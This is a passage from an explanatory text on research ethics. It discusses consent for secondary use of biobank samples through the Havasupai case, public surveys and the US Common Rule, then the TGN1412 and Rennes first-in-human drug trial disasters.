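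The Arizona Court of Appeals was more receptive. It wrote that the injury from such an invasion of privacy is "necessarily subjective, deeply personal", and that perhaps only a jury could put a figure on it. The judges compared the case with two others in which people gave samples willingly but objected to extra tests. In one, an employer tested workers' blood and urine for syphilis and sickle cell anaemia without their consent. In the other, a student gave his school blood for a rubella test and the school also tested it for HIV.

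Those comparisons are imperfect, because an HIV test reveals something about one identifiable student, while a paper on the origins of the Havasupai makes a claim about all of them, including people who never gave blood. *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data* points out that even with donors' names removed, samples that carry the group's name can lead to stigma. The Havasupai who did not take part were third parties, so even perfect consent from the donors could not have covered them.

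Drabiak-Syed (2016), in *Lessons from Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona State University Board of Regents*, argues that researchers should treat group, cultural and dignitary harms as legitimate risks. This makes sense for people who were never asked, since a committee is the only body likely to consider harms to them before the work begins. It is less satisfactory for the donors, because a committee weighs risks against benefits and could decide that the value of a migration study outweighs the offence. If a donor refuses permission, the importance of the research doesn't entitle anyone to take her blood.

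The Havasupai could withhold their own blood without stopping anyone from studying whether people reached the Americas from Asia. Respecting their refusal therefore does not give religious belief a veto over inquiry, as a scientist might fear, or suppress evidence because a community finds it unwelcome. A patient may refuse a transfusion for reasons her doctor thinks are false, and a donor should be just as free to refuse the use of her samples. If few other samples could answer the question, her refusal does hold back research, but that is a reason to try to persuade her rather than override her.

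Reusing a stored sample usually carries almost no physical risk, as defenders of broad consent often point out. That is a good reason for a committee to let researchers ask for samples, but it is weak evidence that donors would agree to a particular use, because most of them could refuse to support a study even when its physical risk is close to zero.

### How donors respond when the uses are named

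In *Do People Care What's Done with Their Biobanked Tissue?*, Tomlinson, Kaplowitz and Faulkner (2014) used an internet survey of 683 people in Michigan to test whether the Havasupai were unusual in caring so much about later research. Describing research that might raise moral concerns reduced the number of people willing to give broad consent and made some of those still willing less confident in their decision, but more than 85% remained willing to donate.

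A larger national survey found more resistance. In June 2014 De Vries and colleagues asked a representative panel of American adults about an imaginary biobank and analysed about 1,600 responses. They called the arrangement "blanket consent" but told respondents that a committee would review each study, so it was closer to broad consent as defined here.

Respondents first rated on a six-point scale how much they agreed that they would donate for any research the biobank allowed. They then said whether they would still donate "even if" researchers might use their sample in each of seven contested ways, presented in random order.

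| Possible use named in the question | Willing to donate |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 68% |
| Stem cells carrying the donor's genetic code | 70.1% |
| Growing human organs in pigs | 64.2% |
| The evolution and origins of ethnic groups | 64.0% |
| Genes that make some people more violent | 58.1% |
| Vaccines against biological weapons, which might involve developing such weapons | 56.5% |
| Patents and profits for companies | 55.2% |
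| Safer and more effective abortion methods | 49.5% |

Willingness fell from the baseline by a statistically significant amount on every question except the one about stem cells. Of the 1,083 people who were willing at first, 762 (70.4%) became unwilling for at least one use.

That last figure probably includes some noise. De Vries and colleagues counted scores of 4 to 6 as willing and 1 to 3 as unwilling, so somebody who slipped from 4 to 3 on one question out of seven counts as having changed her mind. The answers were also hypothetical, about 40% of the people contacted did not take part, and the survey described the committee's work only briefly. The falls in willingness for abortion, patents and weapons are too large to be explained by these problems, but we can't infer from the survey how many donors in a real clinic would refuse.

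The question about ethnic origins, the closest to the Havasupai migration research, lowered willingness by only four percentage points. A biobank that set its policy by national opinion would have treated the subject as a minor worry, even though it was a serious violation for the Havasupai. Average attitudes are a poor guide to the objections of a small community, especially when the research is about that community.

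Demographic information would not help a biobank much in predicting objections either. People's views on politics and abortion predicted who would object to abortion research, but not who would object to patents or weapons. Black respondents were less willing to donate at the outset (48.9%, compared with 70.9% of white respondents). They were also less willing than otherwise similar white respondents when the question mentioned violence genes and the possibility of racial prejudice. A biobank would therefore have to ask people what they object to.

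The same survey also asked how a biobank should seek consent. De Vries, Tomlinson and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the Public’s Reservations about Broad Consent and Study-By-Study Consent*, found that 43.6% of respondents considered a single open-ended consent unacceptable, and 43.0% considered it unacceptable to ask donors about every study. A third of those who had said they would donate on open-ended terms still thought the policy unacceptable, so willingness to donate does not imply approval of the terms.

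Respondents found compromise policies more acceptable. When the biobank warned donors that some research might conflict with their beliefs, 28.1% found the policy unacceptable. The figure was 29.2% when the biobank published its current projects and let donors withdraw, and 34.9% when it gave donors a short list of research types they could exclude. Very few respondents chose any of these policies as the worst option.

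These policies protect against different things. A list of exclusions covers only uses that somebody has already thought of. A list given to the Havasupai in 1990 would not have protected them from migration research if it didn't mention migration. Publishing current projects can alert donors to a new use, but only if they look, and withdrawal cannot undo a finished study. The Havasupai got their blood back in 2010, after papers based on it had already been published.

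Newer research has not produced agreement. *Genes, cells, and biobanks*, a review, concludes that the public has reached no consensus on how biobanks should handle consent. *Japanese attitudes toward cell donation in human brain organoid research* found that many people opposed broad consent for growing small pieces of brain-like tissue from donors' cells. By contrast, Langford, Demaree-Cotton and Johnston (2026), in *Public attitudes towards consent for the donation of surplus frozen eggs*, found support for the information provided by both specific and broad consent, and respondents thought broad consent was better for donors' autonomy. Views on consent seem to depend a good deal on what people are donating and what they imagine researchers will do with it.

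Researchers who ignore such objections can also lose their samples. De Vries and colleagues describe a dispute in Texas, where the state health department routinely collected blood spots from newborns and researchers used them without the parents' knowledge. Parents sued, and the dispute ended with more than 5 million samples destroyed.

### The American broad-consent option

The revised Common Rule includes an optional form of broad consent. It applies only to secondary research, meaning the reuse of identifiable information or samples collected for another study or for a non-research purpose such as medical care. *Understanding Broad Consent* explains that the government published the revision in January 2017 and generally required compliance by 21 January 2019.

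HHS, the federal health department, explained the option in a preamble to the 2017 text, which sets out its interpretation but does not bind anyone. Broad consent has twelve elements, and a form must include all that apply. Six also appear in the rules for ordinary consent:

- foreseeable risks
- expected benefits
- confidentiality
- the right to refuse or leave
- possible commercial profit
- whether the research might sequence the donor's whole genome

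The other six are particular to broad consent:

- the types of research that may take place, in enough detail that a reasonable person would expect the consent to permit them
- which information or samples researchers might use, whether they might share them, and what kinds of institution might do the research
- how long storage and use may last, which can be indefinitely
- unless donors will receive details of each study, a statement that they will not, and that they might have refused some of those studies
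- a statement that donors may not receive clinically relevant results, unless it is certain that they will
- whom to contact with questions or after a research-related harm

These elements would have helped the Havasupai. A reasonable person who reads about "behavioral/medical disorders" would not expect a study of ancient migration. HHS adds that research some people are likely to find controversial may need a fuller description. It also expected institutions to consider seeking specific consent from Native American donors and, where appropriate, consent from the tribe.

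The reasonable-person standard is the weak point, because if most Americans barely mind research on ethnic origins, a committee could conclude that a reasonable person would not need to hear about it. The warning that donors might have refused some studies is more honest, but donors still don't learn which ones.

Refusal also has legal force. Normally a research ethics committee may waive consent if a study poses minimal risk, could not practicably be done without the waiver, and meets several other conditions. But if someone was asked for broad consent and refused, the committee may not waive consent to store or use her identifiable samples or data for secondary research. Some public comments opposed this ban. HHS accepted that committees may not know why a person refused and that the effects could be significant, but it kept the ban so that nobody could override a refusal.

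This protection covers only identifiable material. Under the Common Rule, research on samples that investigators cannot link to a person generally does not count as research on human subjects, so it needs neither consent nor a waiver. If a donor refused to let her blood be used in a study, a laboratory could remove the identifiers and use it in that study anyway. That may protect her privacy, but it does not respect her wish not to contribute. An ordinary consent form for a study that collects identifiable samples must at least disclose whether researchers may later remove the identifiers and use the samples in other research without new consent.

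It is hard to say how many institutions have adopted the option. *Broad-scale informed consent* surveyed American research centres about their consent practices between August and October 2017, before the new provisions applied. HHS expected many investigators to keep to the older routes of using samples without identifiers, using coded samples, or asking for a waiver.

The rule gives hospitals good reasons not to offer broad consent. A hospital that offers it must usually keep track of who agreed and who refused, and committees may not drop any of the required elements. The rule protects people who refuse by ruling out a waiver of consent, but a hospital that never asks can still apply for one. HHS argued that broad consent increases donors' autonomy by giving them a chance to refuse, but they get that chance only if an institution chooses to offer it.

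## TGN1412: a first-in-human trial and its consent form

In March 2006, eight healthy men joined a drug trial in north-west London. Unlike UK Biobank's volunteers, who could not know how researchers would use their blood, these men knew what researchers would do to them. Each would receive one infusion of either a new antibody, TGN1412, or salt water, and staff would then monitor him. But no human had received the antibody before, so its effects on people were unknown. Within 16 hours, all six men who received it needed intensive care.

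TeGenero, a small German company, developed TGN1412. It hired Parexel, a contract research organisation, to run the trial in a unit Parexel leased on the Northwick Park Hospital site.

### From infusion to intensive care

T cells are white blood cells that help direct the immune system's attacks. A T cell normally needs two signals to become active, one through a receptor that recognises a particular target and the other through a surface molecule called CD28. TGN1412 bound to CD28 so powerfully that it could activate T cells without the first signal.

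TeGenero hoped that the drug would mainly multiply regulatory T cells, which restrain other T cells. That could help people with autoimmune diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis, in which the immune system attacks the body. In a chapter for the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007), the immunologist Peter Lachmann found this selectivity surprising. Many other T cells also carry CD28, and the evidence that the drug favoured regulatory cells came from rodents.

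The drug's developers had proposed that the antibody would first stimulate every T cell with CD28. The ordinary cells would then release a chemical that made the regulatory cells multiply, and the regulatory cells would bring the rest under control. Lachmann thought this mechanism should have prompted some caution, because it depended on a balance between cell types that might differ between species.

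Parexel gave the eight men their infusions at ten-minute intervals, starting at 8:00. The second and eighth men received the placebo, so the last of the six TGN1412 doses began at 9:00. Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, who treated the men in intensive care, recorded what followed in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (2006).

| Time after infusion | What happened |
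|---|---|
| 50 to 90 minutes | Severe headache in five men |
| 57 to 95 minutes | Lower back pain in all six |
| 3.5 to 4.7 hours | A fall in blood pressure in all six |
| 5 hours | Signs of respiratory failure in one man |
| 5.3 to 5.8 hours | First dose of a steroid |
| 12 hours | Transfer of the sickest man to intensive care, on a ventilator |
| 15.5 to 16 hours | Transfer of the other five |

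The men had a cytokine storm, an excessive release of the chemicals that immune cells use to signal a threat. It damaged their lungs and kidneys and disrupted blood clotting. Parexel took blood samples eight hours after the infusions, but an outside laboratory analysed them, so the unit's doctors did not have the results as the men deteriorated.

All six men survived, after 4 to 21 days in intensive care. Surgeons had to amputate fingers and toes, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Duff reports on clinical trial safety* (2006).

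Attarwala (2010) claims in *TGN1412* that the first man was already ill when the last dose was given. In the clinical report, the earliest headache began 50 minutes after infusion and the earliest shivering after 58 minutes, so he could have complained before 9:00 only if he was among the quickest to react. A two-hour wait after the first dose would have been long enough to reveal the reaction, because every man had back pain within 95 minutes.

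### Why the monkeys gave no warning

Before giving a drug to people, researchers test it in animals at doses up to many times the intended human dose. They do this to find out which doses are toxic, which organs the drug damages and how large the safety margin is, according to the ABPI's *Guidelines for Phase I clinical trials* (2018). The highest dose that causes no detectable harm is called the no-observed-adverse-effect level.

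TeGenero gave cynomolgus monkeys up to 50 mg of TGN1412 per kilogram once a week for four weeks, and none fell ill. Two cytokines rose considerably in their blood, but two others that drive inflammation did not. TeGenero's chief scientific officer, Thomas Hanke, told New Scientist that the company had been confident because the animals had no drug-related side effects. Bioethics Today's *The Disasterous Clinical Trial in London* relayed a press report that some monkeys had developed swollen lymph nodes. If so, the swelling was a sign that the drug was acting on the immune system. The trial protocol included checks for the same swelling in the volunteers.

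The government appointed an Expert Scientific Group under Gordon Duff to investigate. Science Business' *New approaches needed to make sure Phase I trials are safe* reports that the group found no evidence that the reaction came from anything except the antibody acting on its intended target. But when the group finished its work in late 2006, scientists were still running tests to find out why the monkeys had not reacted the same way.

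Eastwood, Findlay and colleagues (2010) later found that the cytokines probably came from effector memory T cells, which have met an infection before and can respond quickly. In humans these cells carry CD28, but the corresponding cells in cynomolgus monkeys do not, so the antibody could not activate them. Comparing the CD28 molecule in the two species could not reveal the problem, because the important difference was in which cells carried it.

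The UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), maintained that "apparently adequate" testing had not predicted the reaction, according to PharmaTimes' *UK report recommends greater caution at Phase I*. That is fair regarding the specific difference between monkeys and humans, which nobody seems to have known about in March 2006. But scientists did know that monkeys could be a poor guide to drugs of this kind. In November 2005 the Academy of Medical Sciences had warned that a drug may be so selective for its human target that it has little effect in the animals used for safety tests, and that this was true of most monoclonal antibodies, TGN1412's class.

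Lachmann also could not find any measurement of how strongly TGN1412 bound to CD28 in monkeys compared with humans. The measurement is easy to make, and he thought it should be available whenever a company calculates a human dose from animal data. He doubted it would have explained the disaster, since monkeys had tolerated 500 times the volunteers' dose. Still, TeGenero appears to have relied on the similarity between the species without fully testing it.

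### The starting dose, worked both ways

TeGenero chose its starting dose of 0.1 mg/kg by working down from the dose that had not harmed the monkeys. The alternative is to work up from the lowest dose likely to have any effect in humans, called the minimum anticipated biological effect level, or MABEL. Sims, a scientist at AstraZeneca, calculates the TGN1412 dose both ways in the presentation *Calculation of the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level (MABEL)*.

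| Step | Calculation | Dose (mg/kg) |
|---|---|---|
| **Working down from harm** | | |
| Highest harmless dose in monkeys | From the animal tests | 50 |
| Human equivalent | Adjusted for body surface area | 16 |
| Usual minimum safety margin | 16 ÷ 10 | 1.6 |
| TeGenero's larger margin | 16 ÷ 160 | 0.1 |
| **Working up from effect** | | |
| Lowest active concentration in human T cells | 0.1 µg/mL × 2,500 mL of plasma ÷ 70 kg | About 0.003 |
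| Dose that occupies no more than about 10% of CD28 | From the drug's binding strength | About 0.001 |

Sims would have started at 0.001 mg/kg, a hundredth of the dose the men received.

The last row depends on how much of the CD28 in the blood the drug would occupy. At 0.1 mg/kg, a 70 kg man receives 7 mg. Dissolved in 2.5 litres of plasma, that gives a concentration of 18.7 nanomoles per litre, of which about 17.8 remain free once the drug has bound to its target. Half of the CD28 is occupied at a free concentration of 1.88, a figure called the dissociation constant. The share of CD28 that the drug occupies is therefore

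17.8 ÷ (17.8 + 1.88) ≈ 90%.

A dose that occupies 90% of a receptor may be reasonable for a drug that blocks the receptor, because raising the dose further mostly prolongs the effect. But TGN1412 activated its target, CD28, and the first human dose was enough to bind nearly all the CD28 in the blood. TeGenero set that dose far below the monkeys' dose, but the margin gave little protection because the monkeys were much less sensitive to the drug.

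The 0.003 figure rests on a laboratory result published in 2003, so TeGenero could have calculated it before the trial. It is only an estimate, because the result came from the mouse antibody from which TGN1412 was derived, and nobody knew how the two compared in potency. Even so, it should have made a dose about 30 times higher look risky. The Expert Scientific Group concluded, somewhat more conservatively, that the MABEL approach would have lowered the starting dose at least 20-fold, according to *Effective Implementation of the revised EMA First-into-Human (FiH) Guidance*.

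A lower starting dose would not have made TGN1412 safe. Sims points out that researchers who raise the dose step by step eventually reach the range where the drug acts on the body. Starting low gives them a chance to see a mild reaction before a severe one, if the steps are small and the response does not rise too steeply.

### What the volunteers read

Volunteers received a long information sheet before they signed. The Royal Statistical Society quotes the sheet's warning that the study "may involve risks that are currently unforeseen", which is close to the wording in the US Common Rule. Volunteers also read that animals had shown no significant side effects, although animal studies were "not a precise indicator" of what would happen in humans.

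This was true, but it did not tell volunteers how weak the evidence was for a drug of this type. BioEdge's *CONSENT FORM FOR DRUG TRIAL DISASTER FLAWED, SAY CRITICS* quotes Michael Goodyear's objection that the company "failed to adequately disclose the degree of uncertainty" in a first-in-human trial. The sheet also compared the danger of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, to everyday risks by saying that any new drug, cosmetic or restaurant food could cause it, with peanuts and shellfish as examples.

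The most serious omission concerned the cytokine storm. TeGenero's brochure for investigators had raised the possibility of one, because an earlier antibody that stimulated T cells had caused one. A letter on TeGenero's letterhead to the ethics committee called the risk low but said it "cannot be completely excluded", and promised close monitoring. In the opening section's terms, the storm was a known harm with an uncertain probability.

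Accounts differ on what volunteers learned about cytokine release. The Alliance for Human Research Protection's *calling for imapartial investigation* (2006), a campaign group's statement, quotes a side-effects page that lists it as a "very unlikely" event causing a "hive-like allergic reaction". But the Royal Statistical Society found that the term appeared only in the first version of the sheet (23 December 2005), not in the final version (9 February 2006). The campaign group probably had the earlier version. If the Society is right, volunteers who read the final version did not see even this mild description.

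Whoever revised the sheet may have removed the names of the dangers to make it easier to read. The ethics committee had complained that the sheet was too technical, and the final version is dated the day the committee received the response to its questions. "Cytokine release" would have meant little to most readers, but the sheet could have explained in ordinary words that the drug might set off a violent immune reaction that could require intensive care.

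The critics' other complaints also look different depending on who knew what.

| Subject | What volunteers learned | What others knew or could have known |
|---|---|---|
| Why monkeys had tolerated the drug | Nothing about the difference in their T cells | Apparently unknown to everyone in 2006 |
| The limits of animal tests for such antibodies | A general caution about animal studies | Already published in November 2005 |
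| The effect of activating all T cells | Nothing about what would happen if the drug failed to favour regulatory cells | Experts could have inferred it from how the drug worked |
| The chance of receiving the drug | That there was a placebo, but apparently not the odds | Parexel, the regulator and the committee knew that six of the eight would get the drug |
| The timing of doses | That dosing would be staggered "for practical reasons" | Reviewers could have asked for a safe interval, and did not |
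| Emergency care | That staff had trained for anaphylaxis | Parexel could have checked in advance whether it could treat a cytokine storm |

Only the first row describes a risk that was truly unknown. Bromwich and Millum's comparison of two imaginary trials, described earlier, suggests that the researchers' not knowing about this risk would not by itself invalidate the men's consent. The cytokine storm, however, is like the risk that the researcher in their second trial knew about and failed to mention. A general warning about unforeseen risks does not excuse that failure.

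The consent was probably defective, at least for men who read only the final version of the sheet. Healthy volunteers gain nothing medically from a trial, and most would surely want to know that its designers planned to watch for a reaction that could put them in intensive care. TeGenero could reply that it honestly judged the risk to be low and that no sheet can list every remote possibility, but that would be a good reason to leave out a brief rash, not a reaction this serious.

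The campaign group went further, arguing that approval of the trial broke the Nuremberg Code, which generally forbids an experiment if researchers have reason to expect that it will kill or disable someone. This seems too strong, because most first-in-human trials could not go ahead if every possibility of serious injury ruled them out. When researchers have reason to think that such an injury might happen, they should disclose the risk and take precautions.

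The Royal Statistical Society proposed a standard it called "open protocol, hidden allocation". Volunteers would not know who was getting the drug, but they would know everything else about the design, including the odds of getting it and numerical estimates of the risks. The Society recognised that a sponsor could disclose everything it knew and still know very little because it had not tried to find out, so it wanted sponsors to write a formal risk assessment and give it to volunteers, ethics committees and insurers.

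### Payment and the right to leave

Each man was to receive £2,000. *Ethical Considerations in Phase I studies*, a teaching case, describes the expected commitment as three days in the unit and a dozen visits over a month. The ethics committee had asked how Parexel calculated the payment, because the committee considered the amount unusually high and worried that it might tempt people to enrol.

BioEdge reports that volunteers who withdrew early could lose the payment. Nobody could hold them in the unit, but a man who needed the money had a strong reason to stay. A sponsor may reasonably pay less to someone who makes fewer visits, but it would have been fairer to pay volunteers who left early for the days they had already spent in the unit.

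The payment terms had little to do with the injuries. Each infusion took three to six minutes, and the first symptoms came most of an hour later. By then, withdrawing could spare a man further tests but could not remove the antibody from his body. Biobank donors who withdraw can stop some future uses of their samples, but these volunteers needed protection before or during the infusion.

Researchers usually say they pay volunteers for time and inconvenience, not for risk. The Royal Statistical Society suggested a public debate about paying more for riskier trials, partly because volunteers could take a higher fee as a warning that a drug's effects were unusually uncertain. It also noted that even modest payments may lead volunteers to hide medical problems that would exclude them. Paying more for riskier trials could therefore increase the danger to the people who need the money most.

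### Could readers find the information?

Knapp, Raynor and colleagues, in *Performance-based readability testing of participant materials for a phase I trial*, tested whether ordinary readers could use the TGN1412 sheet. They recruited 30 men aged 18 to 40, the same age range as the trial's volunteers. Ten read the original, which was 11 pages and 5,588 words long. Each man then had to find the answers to 21 questions in the sheet and show that he understood them. The questions covered the purpose of the trial, consent, the procedures and the drug's safety.

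The researchers then rewrote the sheet. They added a summary, a table of contents and ten headings, used everyday language, and grouped related facts. They kept the original meaning and did not shorten the text. Twenty other men read the new version in two rounds of ten.

| Result | Original sheet (10 readers) | Rewritten sheet (20 readers) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 5,588 words | 5,682 words |
| Average reading time | 22 minutes | 22 minutes |
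| Average time to answer all 21 questions | 40 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Scores | Six questions found and understood by eight readers or fewer | 17 questions found and understood by all 20 readers |

The six difficult questions included whether the trial had a placebo group, how many follow-up visits it required and which number to call in an emergency after going home. Of the 20 readers of the new version, 17 preferred it after also looking at the original.

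The study was small, and the researchers did not assign readers to the two versions at random. Readers of the new sheet did slightly worse on four questions, three for finding the answer and one for understanding it. The researchers attribute this to chance differences between readers. But these problems hardly explain why readers of the new sheet took 15 minutes less to answer the questions. The rewrite was slightly longer than the original, so the original was difficult mainly because of its organisation and language.

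The men in the test could also search the pages for each answer, which is easier than remembering it when deciding whether to enrol. But real volunteers can ask a doctor questions, and Knapp and colleagues cite a review in which extended discussion improved understanding more than any other method.

Knapp and colleagues did not judge whether the sheet contained the right information. A volunteer who scored 21 out of 21 on the user test would still not have learned that the designers were watching for a cytokine storm. User testing can show that readers cannot find the emergency telephone number, but recognizing that the sheet omits a danger requires relevant expertise.

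### What the reviewers missed

The ethics committee noticed problems with the payment and the technical language, asked about screening for tuberculosis and HIV, and wanted a clinical immunologist to review the animal results. But it did not ask why Parexel planned to dose eight men within about two hours, or what the "appropriate measures" against a cytokine storm would be.

The regulator's medical assessor did not raise these points either. Another MHRA assessor had described how novel the drug was and noted that its activity differed between antibody types and animal species. The medical assessor nevertheless called the balance of benefit and risk favourable for healthy volunteers, who could expect no medical benefit.

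MHRA inspectors later confirmed that Parexel had followed the approved protocol, so two independent reviews had approved giving six men the drug before anyone could see how the first one reacted. The design was not unusual. The Royal Statistical Society examined 34 first-in-human trials with healthy volunteers and a placebo or other control group, and found that the median first group had eight people, six of whom received the drug.

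### Dosing one person first

Ten days after the trial, Mayor (2006) reported in *Severe adverse reactions prompt call for trial design changes* that a specialist had called for new classes of drug to be tested in only one person at a time. The Expert Scientific Group made a similar recommendation for novel and potentially higher-risk drugs. According to CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*, it wanted researchers to give the first dose to one person and allow enough time for a reaction before dosing anyone else, a practice called sentinel dosing.

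The Royal Statistical Society uses two imaginary researchers to show when information from the first person is most valuable. Jones is certain that the chance of a serious reaction is 0.009 for each person. Smith thinks the drug is probably very safe, with a risk of 0.001, but sees a 1% chance that it is very dangerous, with a risk of 0.8. Smith's overall estimate for the first volunteer is almost the same as Jones's:

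0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.8 ≈ 0.009.

If that volunteer has a reaction, Jones still puts the next person's risk at 0.009, but Smith now thinks the drug is very likely the dangerous kind and puts the risk at about 0.71.

If Jones and Smith each dose six people at once, each expects about 0.054 injuries. If they instead dose one person at a time and stop after the first reaction, Jones still expects about 0.053, but Smith expects only about 0.016. Sentinel dosing therefore helps most when researchers do not know what kind of drug they have. TGN1412 was such a drug, because all six men reacted and a longer pause after the first dose would very probably have spared the other five.

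Sentinel dosing limits how many people an unknown effect can injure, but it would not have spared the first man. Whoever goes first takes the risk with the least information, so a fair consent process should tell him that he is the sentinel. If he reacts, researchers must also tell those still waiting to be dosed.

The pause between patients also has to be long enough for the harm to appear. Attarwala describes a trial of fialuridine, a drug for hepatitis B, in which the first case of severe liver damage appeared in the thirteenth week. The researchers stopped treatment, but seven more patients became seriously ill, and five of them died. An earlier study in which 43 patients took the drug for two or four weeks had not at first revealed the danger. A one-day pause would not have revealed it either, and a pause long enough to do so, about three months, would make many trials impractical.

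The European Medicines Agency (2007) drafted a guideline with criteria for identifying high-risk drugs and advice on calculating their first dose in humans. The agency issued the final version in July that year, according to FDAnews' *First-in-Human Trials Guideline Focuses on Lowering, Managing Risks* (2007). The guideline introduced the MABEL approach and precautions between doses within a group, including the use of sentinel volunteers.

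The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017) replaced that version. The revision also covers early trials that combine several parts under one protocol (van Gerven and Bonelli, 2018, *Commentary on the EMA Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks*). The agency's announcement, *Revised guideline on first-in-human clinical trials*, lists guidance on raising the dose, setting a maximum, reviewing data during the trial and deciding when to stop. The agency also expects companies to define what remains uncertain at each stage and explain how they will deal with the resulting risks.

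The Expert Scientific Group also suggested that drugs affecting the immune system might be better tested first in patients with the relevant disease. Patients at least have some prospect of a treatment for their condition, though usually a slight one in a first trial. But they may be frailer than healthy volunteers, and they may agree because they mistake the experiment for care. TeGenero chose healthy men because it expected them to be safer subjects and wanted to avoid interference from patients' other medicines.

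### How often phase 1 trials cause serious harm

Phase 1 trials are the earliest human studies of a drug, and serious injuries in them are rare. In the largest meta-analysis of individual records from healthy volunteers, Emanuel, Bedarida and colleagues (2015) pooled 394 trials at Pfizer's research units. Among the 11,028 people who received a study drug, they counted 34 serious adverse events, a rate of 0.31%, and no deaths or life-threatening events. A serious adverse event is a medical problem that meets criteria such as needing a hospital stay, whether or not the drug caused it.

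Older British figures are of the same order or lower. The Royal Statistical Society cites 171 serious events among 81,471 volunteers between 1992 and 2000, or 0.21%. A survey covering 1986 and 1987 found three severe events in 8,163 entries, or 0.04%, and all three volunteers recovered. Volunteers have also died, including one in Cardiff and one in Dublin. These counts used different definitions and often relied on companies' own reports, so the differences between them are not evidence of a trend.

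A low average risk across phase 1 trials is a poor guide to the risk of an unusual drug, because most of these trials test conventional chemicals and many test drugs that other people have already taken. The MHRA gave the Royal Statistical Society details of 17 first-in-human trials of biological drugs in healthy volunteers, approved between May 2004 and October 2006. Only one of them (about 6%), the TGN1412 trial, had a reported serious and unexpected reaction to the drug. That percentage is far too uncertain to use as a forecast, especially since the TGN1412 disaster prompted the count. But the small number of trials shows how little experience lay behind the assurances in March 2006 that such trials were very safe.

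The risk to each person can also be a misleading measure of whether a trial is acceptable. The Society imagines a drug that would seriously harm one in 5,000 people, and a rule that limits each person's risk to one in 10,000. If researchers recruit two volunteers and randomly choose one to get the drug and the other a placebo, each faces a risk of one in 10,000 and the trial passes. But the expected number of injuries is the same as if they had recruited one volunteer and given that person the drug. The Society therefore recommended that reviewers also estimate how many serious reactions the whole trial is likely to cause.

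### Who pays for an injury

TeGenero declared bankruptcy after the trial. A claim against the company was then worth little more than its insurance would cover, which left Parexel as the other obvious source of compensation. Attarwala reports that the regulator's investigation had found a failure to ensure that the sponsor's insurance was adequate. One argument for paying volunteers only for inconvenience is that they will be properly compensated if something goes wrong, but this depends on someone still being able to pay.

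The Royal Statistical Society recommended insurance for everyone in a first-in-human trial with healthy volunteers. An insurer would want to see the formal risk assessment and would probably do its own, so a high premium could be a sign of a danger the sponsor had played down. The Society also repeated a legal criticism of British trials: recruitment material often implied that volunteers would receive compensation without giving them a contract that guaranteed it.

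In the UK today, a drug trial must have insurance or indemnity to cover the legal liability of those who run it. Liability usually depends on proving fault or a defective product, which can be difficult when an injury was unforeseeable. Under the pharmaceutical industry's guidelines, phase 1 sponsors should therefore give healthy volunteers a binding promise of compensation without proof of negligence. This arrangement is better for unknown risks, but a small company with one drug still needs insurance to back its promise.

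The United States has no general federal requirement to compensate injured research participants. The Common Rule's disclosure requirement, described earlier, allows investigators to tell participants that no compensation is available. Some sponsors and institutions pay voluntarily. Otherwise an injured volunteer may have to rely on her own health insurance or sue, and a lawsuit will often fail if nobody was negligent.

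## The Rennes drug trial: what participants must be told once harm appears

The men in the TGN1412 trial each received a single infusion, so by the time the first of them felt ill, nobody could undo the others' exposure. Ten years later, volunteers in Rennes, France, took a new drug every morning for several days. When one of them went to hospital, the others could still have refused the dose due the next morning.

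The Portuguese company Bial had developed the drug, BIA 10-2474, and hired Biotrial, a French contract research company, to test it. The drug blocks FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down anandamide. Anandamide is a substance in the body that resembles the compounds in cannabis, and Bial hoped that raising its level would relieve pain.

### From the first dose to the death

Two French inquiries reconstructed what happened. *Enquete sur des incidents graves survenus dans le cadre de la realisation* (d'Autume and Duhamel, 2016), written for the government's social affairs inspectorate, examined how the companies ran the trial. *Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee* (ANSM, 2016), by a committee of scientists that the French medicines regulator ANSM set up, investigated the cause of the injuries.

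The first volunteers took the drug on 9 July 2015. By the end of the year 84 people had taken it: 48 had a single dose, 12 had two doses to test the effect of food, and 24 had a daily dose for ten days. Single doses went up to 100 mg and daily doses up to 20 mg. Nobody had a serious adverse event. Two people on 10 mg a day had brief spells of blurred vision, but nobody on 20 mg a day did.

On 6 January 2016, eight more volunteers began a ten-day course, six on 50 mg of the drug a day and two on a placebo. On Sunday 10 January, after the fifth dose, one man developed symptoms that at first seemed minor. Other volunteers apparently alerted a staff member to his condition at about 18:30. A doctor found alarming signs, and Biotrial sent the man to the university hospital, which registered him at 21:28. In its transfer letter, Biotrial mentioned a possible link with the drug.

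Biotrial began giving the other seven volunteers their sixth dose at 8:00 the next morning, before anyone had asked the hospital how the man was. A Biotrial doctor telephoned the hospital at about 9:00. The man's score on a consciousness scale that runs from 3 to 15 had been 14 at 5:12 and fell to 8 by 9:56. The companies stopped dosing that afternoon, and the man died on 17 January.

The other five people on the drug entered hospital between 13 and 15 January, according to d'Autume and Duhamel. The ANSM committee gives the same dates in one passage and earlier ones in another. One person had no symptoms. Two had mild symptoms and left without apparent lasting effects. The other two got worse for three or four days before they improved, and they still had symptoms, mainly problems with coordination and memory, when they left. Medical Xpress' *Experts blame 'toxic' drug for deadly French medical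 trial* (2016) reported that four survivors had brain damage. The committee gave more detail on the scans, which showed brain abnormalities in three survivors and a small spot in a fourth that soon disappeared.

### Could the companies have foreseen the harm?

Bial had tested the drug in mice, rats, dogs and monkeys. Three rodents had brain lesions and some monkeys had damaged nerve fibres in the brainstem, but only at very high doses. The ANSM committee thought such lesions were fairly common in rodent studies and did not amount to a warning. It also cautioned against hindsight, because animals given enormous doses show so many kinds of damage that, after an accident, an investigator will probably find some that matches what happened. The drug looked less safe in animals than similar drugs had, but the committee found nothing that should have ruled out a human trial.

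The dose plan is harder to defend. Bial could expect from the animal data that somewhere between 10 and 40 mg would block FAAH completely in people. In the volunteers, 5 mg was almost enough to do this. The 50 mg dose was about ten times what was needed to block FAAH, and Bial planned to reach 100 mg. Each earlier increase had doubled the daily dose, but the last one, from 20 to 50 mg, multiplied it by 2.5. The committee thought it was common sense to take smaller steps near the top of the range.

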